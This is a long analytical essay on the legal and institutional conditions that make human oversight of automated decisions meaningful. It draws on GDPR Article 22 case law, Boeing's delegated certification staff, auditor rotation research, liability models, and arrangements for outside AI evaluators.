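Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Article 22 may not apply if a person reviews the output before it takes effect, so an organisation that relies on this exclusion needs the review to count as human involvement.

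In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection regulators advised that human review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have "the authority and competence to change the decision" and should consider all the relevant data. If a clerk can only click "confirm", or is allowed to change the result but cannot understand it, the decision may count as fully automated even though a person signed it. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they are influential.

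The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning in April 2023 to Uber drivers who had lost their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber argued that its risk team had made the decisions. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court rejected it and described the human involvement as little more than symbolic. In a parallel case, it ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to explain how it used automated fraud scores and earnings profiles. The Ola ruling deals mainly with what drivers may learn about such systems, so it offers less guidance on what makes a reviewer adequate.

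In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. Article 22 of the GDPR may therefore still apply when a lender's employee makes the final decision but nearly always follows the score.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about it. This is the largest fine so far for breaching the article. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that received the original complaint, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. This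 is an easier case because the regulator found no reviewer at all, so even a final ruling may be of little help in judging decisions by reviewers who are present but unqualified.

No court appears to have decided whether a reviewer's decisions still count when only her training has expired. Suppose a bank requires its loan reviewers to take a course every two years. Anna's certificate ran out in March, but she still reads each file and overturns about one refusal in 15. Ben's certificate is valid, but for a year he has spent ten seconds on each refusal and approved them all. Under the guidelines' wording, Anna's decisions look safer than Ben's because she still has the power and ability to change the outcome. Her expired certificate would be evidence against the bank, especially if the AI system had changed since her course, but it should not be decisive.

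An expired mandate is more serious than an expired certificate. If the bank had withdrawn Anna's power to overturn refusals and she could now only recommend changes, her review would fail for lack of authority, however good her judgement was. If her computer still accepted her changes and the bank honoured them, a court would have to decide whether her formal or her actual power counted, and its decision is hard to predict.

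A reviewer with a title and a valid certificate can therefore fail to count under Article 22 if she lacks authority in practice, whereas the de facto officer doctrine can save an official's decision on the strength of her reputation even though she lacked formal standing. The EU AI Act's duty to assign competent overseers may add to the pressure on organisations, but the Act does not state that a breach voids the resulting decision.

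### Choosing a remedy

When Holt's hospital discovers in April that her appointment ended in December, it should first find out whether anything else has lapsed, such as her skill at catching the tool's misses. She read about 1,250 scans in those months. At the error rate assumed earlier, one missed bleed in every 500 scans, the tool would have missed two or three bleeds. The expected number that both she and the tool missed is 0.25 if she was still catching 90% of the tool's misses, and 0.75 if her skill had faded and she was catching 70%.

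In the first case, the medical director can confirm her orders and correct the file. In the second, the hospital should have another radiologist reread the scans that neither Holt nor the tool flagged, starting with patients who can still benefit from treatment. The missing appointment may have alerted the hospital, but confirming it retroactively would not help a patient with an untreated bleed.

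Orders to stop a system need separate treatment. If Holt switched the tool off in February because it was missing bleeds, treating her order as void would imply that the tool should have stayed on. The hospital should keep it off until someone with current authority has reviewed her reasons.

| Remedy | When it fits | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Void the decision** | The affected person objected in time, or the decision-maker knew that she lacked authority | People who relied on the decision, and the organisation, which has to start again and may have missed a deadline |
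| **Uphold it** | The defect was an honest mistake on paper and the decision-maker was competent | The person it went against. Coppard remortgaged his house to pay for his appeal |
| **Validate it later** | Many decisions share one defect, and the body validating them has the power to make them itself | Affected people, who lose a legal claim, and later ones, if officials learn that mistakes cost nothing |
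| **Review it again** | The decision-maker's skill or independence is in doubt and the harm is still reversible | The organisation, and other people who must wait while its experts recheck old cases |

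## Organisational pressure and authority that exists only on paper

Holt's employer can leave her licence, appointment and login in place and still take away her authority in practice, by making it too slow, or too risky for her career, to stop the haemorrhage tool. A refresher course would not restore that authority.

### Four kinds of pressure and their signs

The simplest pressure is a quota that leaves too little time to review. An inspector can look for it by comparing the number of scans Holt has signed with the hours she had. Kovrr, a vendor of risk-management software, recommends this check on its blog as "a five-minute exercise that settles it". The check can reveal an impossible pace but little else, because an average doesn't show how a reviewer divided her time among scans. If Holt spends ten seconds on each of 90 clear scans and five minutes on each of ten doubtful ones, she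 averages 39 seconds a scan. A colleague who spends 39 seconds on every scan has the same average.

An employer can also treat every override as an exception, so that agreeing with the tool takes one click while disagreeing takes a form and a manager's consent. A high approval rate for override requests can be a bad sign. If managers approved all 20 of last year's requests, they may be supportive, or staff may have had 60 doubts and raised only the 20 that nobody could refuse. The override rate is also hard to interpret. If a tool misses one bleed in 500 scans, even a perfect reviewer would correct a miss in only 0.2% of cases, so a rate near zero could reflect either a good tool or an inattentive reviewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking reviewers for a written reason whether they agree or disagree, and auditing a sample of the agreements. That would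 remove the extra effort of disagreeing, though busy reviewers would probably paste in the same reason every time.

Threats to pay or career are harder to observe because nobody has to state them. An inspector can look at people's ratings, raises and assignments in the year after they override the system. But few people override anything important, so the results depend heavily on chance. If one in five employees gets a poor rating each year, there is a 26% probability that at least two of five employees who overrode the system will get one by chance.

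The most visible pressure is removing someone who has dissented. The timing of a dismissal can suggest retaliation, but it is unreliable evidence. An employer may have an unrelated reason to dismiss someone who has just objected, while an employer who wants to hide retaliation may wait for the next reorganisation. A lack of reprisals in a workplace may also mean that nobody has dared to dissent.

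### Boeing's delegated safety staff

Boeing is the best-documented example of these pressures. Stars and Stripes (2021) reports that the FAA has too few staff to review new Boeing aircraft fully by itself. It therefore grants the company an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets a unit of Boeing employees approve designs, witness tests and inspect aircraft on the government's behalf.

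According to an expert panel's review in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024), a member of Boeing's unit is legally distinct from the company while performing a delegated task and must act independently of it. Boeing must give members enough authority to do the work and protect that work from interference and conflicting duties. Boeing received its first delegations in 2009, and the unit has more than 1,000 members.

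Boeing pays the employees who approve designs on the FAA's behalf, and it controls most of the rewards and penalties for using that authority. An employee who refuses to approve a design may delay a project that matters to the people who influence her salary and promotion.

Surveys suggest that a substantial minority of unit members have felt this conflict. An internal Boeing review in 2016, during the development of the 737 MAX, found that about a third of the safety unit's employees were concerned about interference, according to Stars and Stripes. In 2020 the FAA was formally investigating whether unit members had faced "undue pressure", HeraldNet reported. When the FAA ran its own survey a year later, 35% of the Boeing employees who took part raised conflicts of interest and a lack of independence, Levin reported in *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*.

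The 35% figure is uncertain because it represents only about 11 people. Fox Business' *FAA to review Boeing employee reports of pressure over safety issues* reports that 32 of about 1,400 employees took part. Even if the FAA had chosen the 32 at random, the true share could be anywhere from about 20% to 52%. Boeing's own 2019 survey of these employees had a 60% response rate, well above the 30–40% typical of such surveys, according to Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce*. However, Boeing did not release the full results of its follow-up.

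The comments in the FAA's survey are more informative than the percentage. Employees said that the pressure was not always overt and could come from engineers trying to stay on schedule. One said, "I feel undue pressure but I stand up to it." That employee had not lost effective standing, so counting everyone who feels pressure will overstate the number who give in to it. It will also miss people who have adapted so well to the schedule that they no longer notice the pressure.

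### What the 2020 law changed

After the two MAX crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. Justia's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* (2020) reproduces the section of the Act that makes it unlawful for a supervisor at a company like Boeing to interfere with a unit member's work. The FAA can fine the supervisor for each violation, and members must promptly report interference, according to PolicyRisk's *Interference with the Duties of Organization Designation Authorization Unit Members*. Penalising the supervisor personally makes sense because a fine on Boeing alone might not deter a manager from interfering.

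The law's weakness is its definition of interference, which FindLaw's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* gives in full. Interference means either "blatant or egregious" statements or behaviour, such as threats, that a reasonable person would think were meant to influence the unit member improperly, or other duties that conflict with the delegated work. This probably covers a manager who shouts at an engineer for rejecting a test result, but not one who stays polite, gives her next project to somebody else and rates her "average" that year.

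The expert panel, whose review Congress had ordered in the same law, found evidence of this quieter kind of pressure. Over the year to February 2024, it read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, studied seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews. By then Boeing had moved the administration of the unit away from its design engineers and appointed an ombudsperson to advise members. The panel concluded that the restructuring had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation but not removed them, particularly in decisions on salary and the order in which staff are furloughed. Some members said that after they raised concerns, their managers behaved differently towards them or made changes to their assignments that they had not requested.

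Several findings describe changes made mainly on paper. Boeing had given engineers in the unit new supervisors, but some had little or no contact with them and still reported to their old ones. Written procedures still described the old structure. Each engineer's company supervisor, who influenced her pay and career, also took part in the yearly audit of her work for the FAA. Boeing had a confidential reporting system called Speak Up, but employees distrusted its anonymity and preferred to tell their managers. Some managers could end up investigating reports from their own part of the company.

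Pressure could also come from the regulator. FAA staff described cases in which FAA managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled unit members and the FAA's own oversight team without consulting them. A member who resisted pressure from her employer might therefore still be overruled by the FAA. The rules against interference had also made some employees reluctant to discuss compliance with unit members at all, in case a heated conversation counted as interference.

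The panel's report does not establish how common retaliation was. It describes what "some" interviewees said, without counts, and Boeing's lawyers had briefed some interviewees beforehand. The panel also asked Boeing for figures on whether its reforms were working and received none. Still, many of the panel's structural findings, such as the supervisor's part in the audit, do not depend on how anyone felt about pressure.

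The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). A month later, the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General found in *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) that the FAA still had trouble dealing with allegations of undue pressure in Boeing's factories. AIN's *DOT IG* (2024) reports that the audit found the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production "not effective", partly because the agency did not use data to decide what to inspect.

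### How the FAA shortened and restored Boeing's authority

Boeing's delegation expires, which gives the FAA leverage over the company that it does not have over an individual manager. The standard renewal is for five years. In 2022 the FAA granted only three because it wanted to assess improvements still in progress, according to a senator's letter that the Senate Commerce Committee (2025) published. In May 2025 the FAA granted another three years, saying it had seen "improvements in most areas", Shepardson reported for Reuters.

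The FAA also withdrew and later returned one power, the right to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that a finished aircraft is safe to operate (FAA, 2026).

| Date | The FAA's decision |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Stops Boeing from issuing certificates for the 737 MAX, after the crashes |
| 2022 | Stops Boeing from issuing them for the 787, because of production problems; renews the wider delegation for three years |
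| May 2025 | Renews the wider delegation for three more years, from 1 June |
| September 2025 | Lets Boeing certify some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks |
| July 2026 | Lets Boeing certify all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, from 20 July |

Withdrawing part of the authority is a more credible sanction than refusing to renew all of it. If the FAA ended the whole delegation, it would have to do the work of more than 1,000 people without enough staff, and Boeing knows this. Inspecting finished aircraft is a smaller job, which the FAA took over for years.

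The alternating weeks were also a good test because Boeing and the FAA certified the same models in the same months, so a clear difference in their findings would have pointed to the certifier and not the aircraft. After eight months the FAA judged the results comparable. But Boeing's staff knew about the comparison, and people are probably more careful when someone is checking their work every other week. The test also covered production, whereas the panel's most worrying findings concerned engineers who judge whether a design complies with the rules. If one of them keeps an objection to herself, an inspector may find nothing wrong with the finished aircraft for years.

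### Protection from dismissal in EU law

Unlike the AI Act, the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 expressly protects overseers from dismissal, though only at companies such as Uber that organise work through an app. Under Article 10, a platform must employ enough people to oversee the automated systems that monitor workers or make decisions about them, and must evaluate the effects of those decisions at least every two years. The overseers must have the competence, training and authority for the job, including authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss them, discipline them or otherwise treat them badly for doing this job.

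EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. If a country is late, an overseer at Uber there cannot rely on Article 10 directly against the company, because a directive binds governments and not private employers. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can.

Even in a country that has met the deadline, the overseer may struggle to prove why she lost her job. If drivers and couriers can show facts suggesting that a platform dismissed them for using their rights, the Directive generally requires the platform to prove otherwise. That rule covers people who work through the platform and does not mention the staff who oversee its algorithms.

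It is also unclear under Article 10 whether declining to renew an overseer's contract counts as the equivalent of dismissal or as adverse treatment. Suppose a platform hires overseers on one-year contracts and does not renew the contract of the one who reversed the most account suspensions. In *Jiménez Melgar* (2001), a case about a pregnant worker, the EU's Court of Justice held that letting a fixed-term contract run out is not normally a dismissal, though it can still be unlawful discrimination. A court might still decide that Article 10 covers non-renewal. The same doubt arises if the platform quietly moves the overseer to a team that checks invoices, on the same pay, because it can claim that the team was short of staff.

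The GDPR has protected a similar role since 2018. Many organisations must appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on the law and monitors whether they follow it. Article 38(3) forbids the organisation to instruct the officer on how to do these tasks, or to dismiss or penalise her for doing them, and it gives her a direct line to top management. Guidelines from the EU's data protection regulators interpret "penalise" broadly. A delayed promotion, a withheld benefit or the threat of either can count. This is much wider than the American ban on "blatant or egregious" behaviour. However, Article 38(3) does not give the officer any power to stop unlawful processing, so an organisation can respect her independence and still ignore her advice.

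In *Leistritz* (2022), a German company dismissed its data protection officer about six months after appointing her, saying that it was outsourcing the work. Article 38(3) of the GDPR forbids dismissing officers for performing their tasks, so it may allow a dismissal that results from a genuine restructuring. She had a stronger case under German law, which allows dismissal only for a serious reason, even when the dismissal is unrelated to data protection. The Court of Justice held that countries may impose this stricter rule as long as it does not prevent an organisation from replacing an officer who is no longer fit for the role.

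German law also protects many officers from dismissal for a year after their appointment ends. AI law could similarly require an employer to justify any dismissal, non-renewal or transfer within a year of a contested override. The justification should go to somebody outside the overseer's management chain. However, an overseer who expected a bad review could protect herself by overriding something first. The rule would also not address quotas, which affect everyone equally and so give no individual grounds to complain of unfair treatment.

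### The disputed dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The reason remains in dispute, and the Associated Press reports both sides' accounts (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details, but said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

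The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator the company had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They also said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

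Both accounts involve the handling of information, so the timing of the dismissals cannot show which is right. An outsider would need to see the messages, the policy in force when the researchers sent them, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke the same policy. A company could reasonably dismiss even safety researchers for sharing material they had no right to share, but the policy would be a poor reason to dismiss them if they shared only what their job required.

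Under a rule like Article 10, which protects people from dismissal for exercising their functions, the parties would still argue over whether these messages were part of the researchers' functions. An employer can avoid much of that argument by agreeing in writing, before an investigation starts, what its staff may tell an outside evaluator and who decides in doubtful cases. Such an agreement matters more now that some AI companies have evaluators working inside them.

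### Whether heavier penalties would make overseers more careful

If pressure from employers makes overseers more likely to approve, one might try to counter it with heavier penalties for approving something harmful. Holt would have a reason to resist a quota if she could be fined heavily for missing a bleed.

An economic model in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) gives some reason for doubt. In the model, a company builds an AI tool and a doctor decides whether to consult it. One of the two patient groups is disadvantaged, and making the tool accurate for that group costs the company more. The doctor knows how accurate the tool is for each group. If it is less accurate for disadvantaged patients and she follows a wrong recommendation for one of them, she pays a penalty. The model leaves out ordinary malpractice claims.

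As the penalty rises from zero, the doctor at first consults the tool less often for disadvantaged patients, the group the penalty is supposed to protect. At higher penalties, her use recovers because the company makes the tool more accurate for these patients.

A stripped-down version with invented numbers shows why. Let b be the benefit of choosing the right treatment, ℓ the penalty, ρ the tool's accuracy, and p the doctor's confidence in her own best guess. If she consults the tool, she expects ρb − (1 − ρ)ℓ. If she relies on her own judgement, she expects pb. She therefore consults the tool only when

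p < ρ − (1 − ρ)ℓ/b.

Assume that her confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100% across her patients.

| Penalty as a multiple of the benefit | Tool's accuracy | Cases in which she consults the tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 80% |
| 1 | 90% | 60% |
| 2 | 90% | 40% |
| 2 | 95% | 70% |

Doubling the penalty from one to two reduces the doctor's use of the tool from 60% to 40%, though in many of the cases where she now avoids it, the tool would have been right more often than she would. Her use rises to 70% only because somebody else improves the tool.

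The model fits Holt's situation only partly. Its doctor can decline to use the AI, while Holt's employer requires her to review the AI's output. The model also has no variable for how carefully someone checks the output, which heavier penalties are supposed to improve, so it cannot rule out that a penalty would make Holt read more closely. Luan and colleagues treat the doctor and the hospital as a single decision-maker, so their result cannot show whether it is better to punish one or the other. The model's main lesson for overseers is that a penalty works best when it falls on someone who can fix the underlying problem.

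Holt would probably protect herself by overcalling. If a missed bleed is nine times as bad for her as a false alarm, she should raise the alarm whenever she thinks the chance of a bleed is above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%. Some of that caution is welcome in a head scan, but every alarm takes a colleague's time. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a system that refers more and more cases to a human reviewer. Past a certain point, safety falls because the reviewer tires and starts to approve everything. This result rests on a reasonable assumption about fatigue, not on data from real people.

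Penalties can also lead people to hide problems, as they did when missile officers at Malmstrom cheated on their tests. An overseer who faces a large fine for a missed bleed has a strong reason not to report one she discovers a week later, even though reporting it might still help the patient.

Rewards may do better, depending on their design. According to *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), traditional ways of using AI advice give people little reason to think for themselves. In its experiments, incentives that adjusted to the situation reduced overreliance and improved joint performance, while fixed incentives led participants to chase the reward at the expense of good decisions. A fixed bonus for each override would presumably have the same effect on Holt.

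### Putting the liability on the organisation

The main reply to the proposal is that the organisation should be liable, because it sets the quota, chooses the tool and decides what happens to people who object. Blaming the overseer can hide the organisation's role. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. JOLT Digest calls the driver a "liability sponge". She was partly to blame, because she had been streaming a television show, but Uber had given her a job in which attention reliably fades.

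People may be inclined to blame the human anyway. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) describes a bank where a lending team of one employee and one AI rejected qualified applicants from a protected group. It finds that when the two share responsibility for such a failure, observers shift that responsibility towards the human. A manager or jury deciding whether to punish an overseer might therefore start with a biased view of her share of the fault.

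Some governments already target the people who control the conditions of oversight. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) reports that Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, forbids anyone to obstruct or disable mechanisms for human oversight of AI. The paper also lists personal liability for named officers among the risks of weak oversight in several Asian countries. Holt cannot fund enough reviewers, but an officer who faces that liability has a reason to do so.

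Organisational liability has limits too. In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance firm, models companies that sell human oversight of AI work and promise in the contract to pay a penalty if it fails. A client cannot see whether the overseers are capable, and appointment letters and training records are a poor guide. A promise to pay a large enough penalty is better evidence, because a company without capable people could not afford to make it. But clients can prove only some failures, so the penalty has to exceed the loss. If a client can prove 85% of failures, the penalty must be at least 1.18 times the loss (1/0.85). If the client checks the work with an AI that shares some of the supplier's blind spots, and so misses 40% of the failures it could otherwise prove, the penalty must be at least 1.96 times the loss (1/(0.85 × 0.6)). In Bauer's account, American courts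 will enforce only compensation for the loss, which would make such a promise worthless as evidence of good oversight. English courts may allow more, though Bauer knows of no court that has done so to protect human oversight.

Moving all liability to the organisation could also make the overseer less careful, if she then had nothing to lose by signing scans unread. Obidzinski and Oytana (2022) modelled how to divide liability between the maker of an algorithm and its human operator. They found that a negligence rule, under which people pay only if they were careless, generally gives the best result where courts can apply it. Under this rule, Holt's hospital would be liable for a bleed she missed at 15 seconds a scan, and Holt would be liable if she had enough time but signed without opening the images.

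A court would need evidence to tell these cases apart, and the hospital holds most of it. The hospital should have to keep records of the quota, the staffing on each shift and any warnings it received from its overseers. If it cannot produce them, the court could presume that the working conditions caused the miss. Without that presumption, the timestamp on Holt's signature might be the only evidence, and it would make her look careless even if the hospital had given her no time to check properly.

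## Fixed terms, rotation and reappointment

Even if the law stopped Holt's hospital from dismissing her over an override, the hospital could wait for her two-year appointment to end and choose someone more agreeable. An end date can therefore weaken an overseer, although it can also protect her.

A fixed term protects an overseer if nobody can remove her without a good reason before it ends, and it limits her power if she loses the post on a known date unless she is reappointed. Rotation forces her to leave a particular bank, company or hospital before she grows too close to the people there, though she may do the same job elsewhere.

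A single rule rarely does all of this. If the hospital can cancel Holt's appointment with a week's notice, the two-year term limits her power but doesn't protect her. The 120-day limit that several US attorneys outstayed also limits the holder without protecting them. A firm whose audit partner must leave a client after five years can still take her off the job in year two. The length of a term therefore means little unless one also knows who can end it early and whether the holder can be reappointed.

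### The case for a single term

An overseer who wants to be reappointed has a reason to please whoever makes the decision. Suppose a second five-year term is worth €500,000 more to her than her next-best job, and she thinks that raising an awkward objection would cut her chance of getting it from 80% to 60%. The objection would then cost her an expected €100,000, a cost she wouldn't face if the law forbade a second term.

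Several institutions have adopted single terms without reappointment. Members of the European Central Bank's executive board serve eight years and cannot be reappointed. Judges of the European Court of Human Rights served renewable six-year terms until 2010, and now serve a single nine-year term. Erik Voeten's *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008), a study of dissenting opinions under the old system, found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to side with their own governments.

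The effect of reappointment depends heavily on who decides it. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and checked a sample of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the choice of auditor contributed. But it suggests that renewal is most dangerous when the organisation being overseen makes the decision. When the regulator decides instead, the incentive to win renewal can be useful. The FAA gave Boeing a reason to please it by renewing the company's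 delegation for three years instead of five.

One drawback of a single term is that the overseer's expertise is lost when it ends. An overseer who needs a year to learn the job spends half of a two-year term learning but only a fifth of a five-year term, which is why single terms tend to be long.

An overseer who can't be reappointed can also be deterred from objecting by the hope of a later job. Say the overseer above has a 10% chance of a job worth €2 million to her at the company she oversees, and the objection would halve that chance. Objecting again costs her €100,000 in expectation, and barring a second term doesn't reduce that cost. The bar may even increase the pressure on her, since she knows she will be looking for work. A waiting period before she can join the company would help if it is long enough for the company to lose interest in hiring her.

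Finally, an overseer who cannot stay in the post might stop trying in her last year. There is some evidence from auditing on whether this happens.

### Existing designs

The table compares the rules for data protection officers in EU institutions (Article 44 of Regulation 2018/1725), auditors, and lead examiners at large US banks. The EU audit rules apply to listed companies, banks and insurers.

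| Role | Time limit | Who reappoints | Who can remove early | Waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection officer, EU institution | Three to five years, renewable | The institution | The institution, if the officer no longer meets the conditions for the job and the EDPS consents | None in Article 44 |
| Audit firm, EU | Ten years; countries may allow 20 after a public tender, or 24 with joint auditors | Shareholders | Shareholders, on proper grounds | Four years before returning |
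| Lead audit partner, EU | Seven years | Her firm | Her firm | Three years before returning |
| Audit firm, US | None | The client's audit committee | The audit committee | None |
| Lead audit partner, US | Five years | Her firm | Her firm | Five years before returning |
| Lead examiner, large US national bank | About five years, under agency policy | The agency | The agency | One year before working for that bank |

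The EU institutions' officers have the strongest protection against early removal. An institution needs an outside body's consent to dismiss its officer mid-term, but it can decline to reappoint her when her term ends without that consent. An institution that chooses three-year terms gets this opportunity more often than one that chooses five-year terms. Before 2018 an officer could serve for at most ten years, so in her final term she had no reappointment to seek. The present regulation has no such cap, so an officer can stay longer, but she always has a reason to please her employer.

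EU law similarly bars shareholders from dismissing an audit firm merely because it disagrees with the company about an accounting treatment. American audit committees have no such restriction, although listed companies must publicly disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements.

Both systems also restrict which jobs auditors can take afterwards. In the EU, a lead audit partner must wait two years before taking a senior management post at a listed company she has audited. In the US, members of the audit team must wait a year before taking a job at the company that involves overseeing its accounts.

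### What happens when auditors change

New auditors seem to make more mistakes. *Audit Firm Tenure and Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Carcello and Nagy, 2004) found that fraud by American companies was more likely in an audit firm's first three years with a client than in the middle years, and no more likely after a long relationship. However, most of the companies that changed auditors did so by choice, and a company planning fraud has a reason to replace an auditor who knows it well.

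Italy provides a better test because it has required listed companies to change audit firms since the 1970s. A firm could serve three terms of three years and then had to leave. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that incoming firms worked about 17% more hours than usual in their first year, but that the quality of the audited accounts was lower in the first three years than later.

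The Italian rule also allows a test of the reappointment argument, because an audit firm could hope for another term during its first two terms but not during its third. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, examined companies from 1985 to 2004 and found that auditors were most conservative in the last term, as the argument predicts. But by then the firm also had six years' experience of the client, so the design can't fully separate the effect of losing the incentive to seek reappointment from the effect of knowing the business better. The result does count against the idea that people make less effort once they know they are leaving.

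Changing the audit partner is cheaper than changing the firm, because the rest of the team stays. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) used unusually direct data from China on how often auditors made companies correct their draft accounts. Corrections were more frequent in a departing partner's final year and in the new partner's first. A plausible explanation for the final-year increase is that the departing partner knows a colleague will soon inspect her work.

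*On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021), the largest American study, is less encouraging. It used the US audit regulator's records on many listed companies and found no evidence that audit quality fell over a partner's five years, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it. If closeness does little damage within five years, there is little for rotation to repair. The study can't show what would happen if partners stayed for 20 years, because the rule forbids it.

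Overall, the evidence favors a long term with a fixed end over frequent changes. It also suggests an addition that would take little work at Holt's hospital. Before taking over, Lind could re-read a sample of the scans from Holt's last three months. Holt would then have a reason to stay careful, and Lind would learn what the tool gets wrong.

### Bank examiners who live with the bank

Examiners work year-round on the premises of large American banks and may start to see things as the bankers do. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has therefore had a policy of rotating lead examiners after about five years. The European Central Bank similarly appoints the heads of its bank supervision teams for three to five years.

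The best study of rotation in bank supervision concerns agencies instead of individuals. Many smaller American banks have a state charter, and state and federal supervisors take turns examining them on a schedule the banks can't influence. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compared the two supervisors' ratings of the same banks. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who then partly offset the downgrades with more frequent upgrades. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures.

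Alternation kept banks from relying on a lenient supervisor forever. It also exposed a difference between the agencies that nobody would have seen if each bank had kept one examiner. The drawback was that banks faced two standards under one set of rules. The researchers found no support for the theory that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. They attributed the difference partly to the weight each agency gave to the local economy, which rotating individual examiners within an agency would not change.

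Factory inspections provide suggestive evidence about individuals. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when they had visited the factory before. They also reported fewer when the supplier paid for the audit, which fits the Gujarat result.

### The EU's scientific panel and Anthropic's trust

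The AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the Commission's AI Office on general-purpose AI models, the kind that power chatbots and agents. The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model. Under the Commission's implementing regulation of March 2025, the panel has up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission selects the members and decides whether to renew their terms.

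AI companies have no vote on reappointment, which removes the worst version of the problem. But the Commission decides on reappointment and the AI Office is part of it, so an expert who says the Office is too lenient with a company would be criticising part of the body that controls her next term. The Act does not set grounds for removing a member early, so her protection against removal depends on the Commission's own rules. The panel cannot demand information from a provider and has to ask the Commission to request it. Members must keep what they learn confidential, and the Act gives them no right to publish an alert that the AI Office ignores.

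Under the design Anthropic announced in 2023 for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, five trustees with no financial stake in the company eventually choose a majority of its board. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Because the trustees decide on renewal, they are under pressure to get on with one another, and the risk is that they keep re-electing people like themselves. A one-year term would be alarming if Anthropic's managers decided on renewal instead. The announcement gave no limit on reappointments and no grounds for removing a trustee mid-term. It did disclose that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, and so could end all the trustees' authority at once.

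The Trust's main power is over who sits on the board. It is also entitled to notice of certain major corporate actions, but the announcement included no promise that it could publish its concerns.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compared them to resident bank examiners.

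The comparison holds for access but not for tenure. A bank cannot remove its examiners, because the law puts them there. Soon after Amodei's pledge, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over Anthropic "that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". "Ongoing" describes an intention and sets no minimum period for which Anthropic must let METR stay.

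Gyges is right that a voluntary arrangement gives METR no security of tenure, but goes too far in concluding that it cannot be a meaningful check. If Anthropic expelled METR, journalists and investors would ask what the team had found. That is probably a strong deterrent while Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, but could be weaker in a few years. Money is less of a worry, because Anthropic does not pay METR for the work and METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their staff, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

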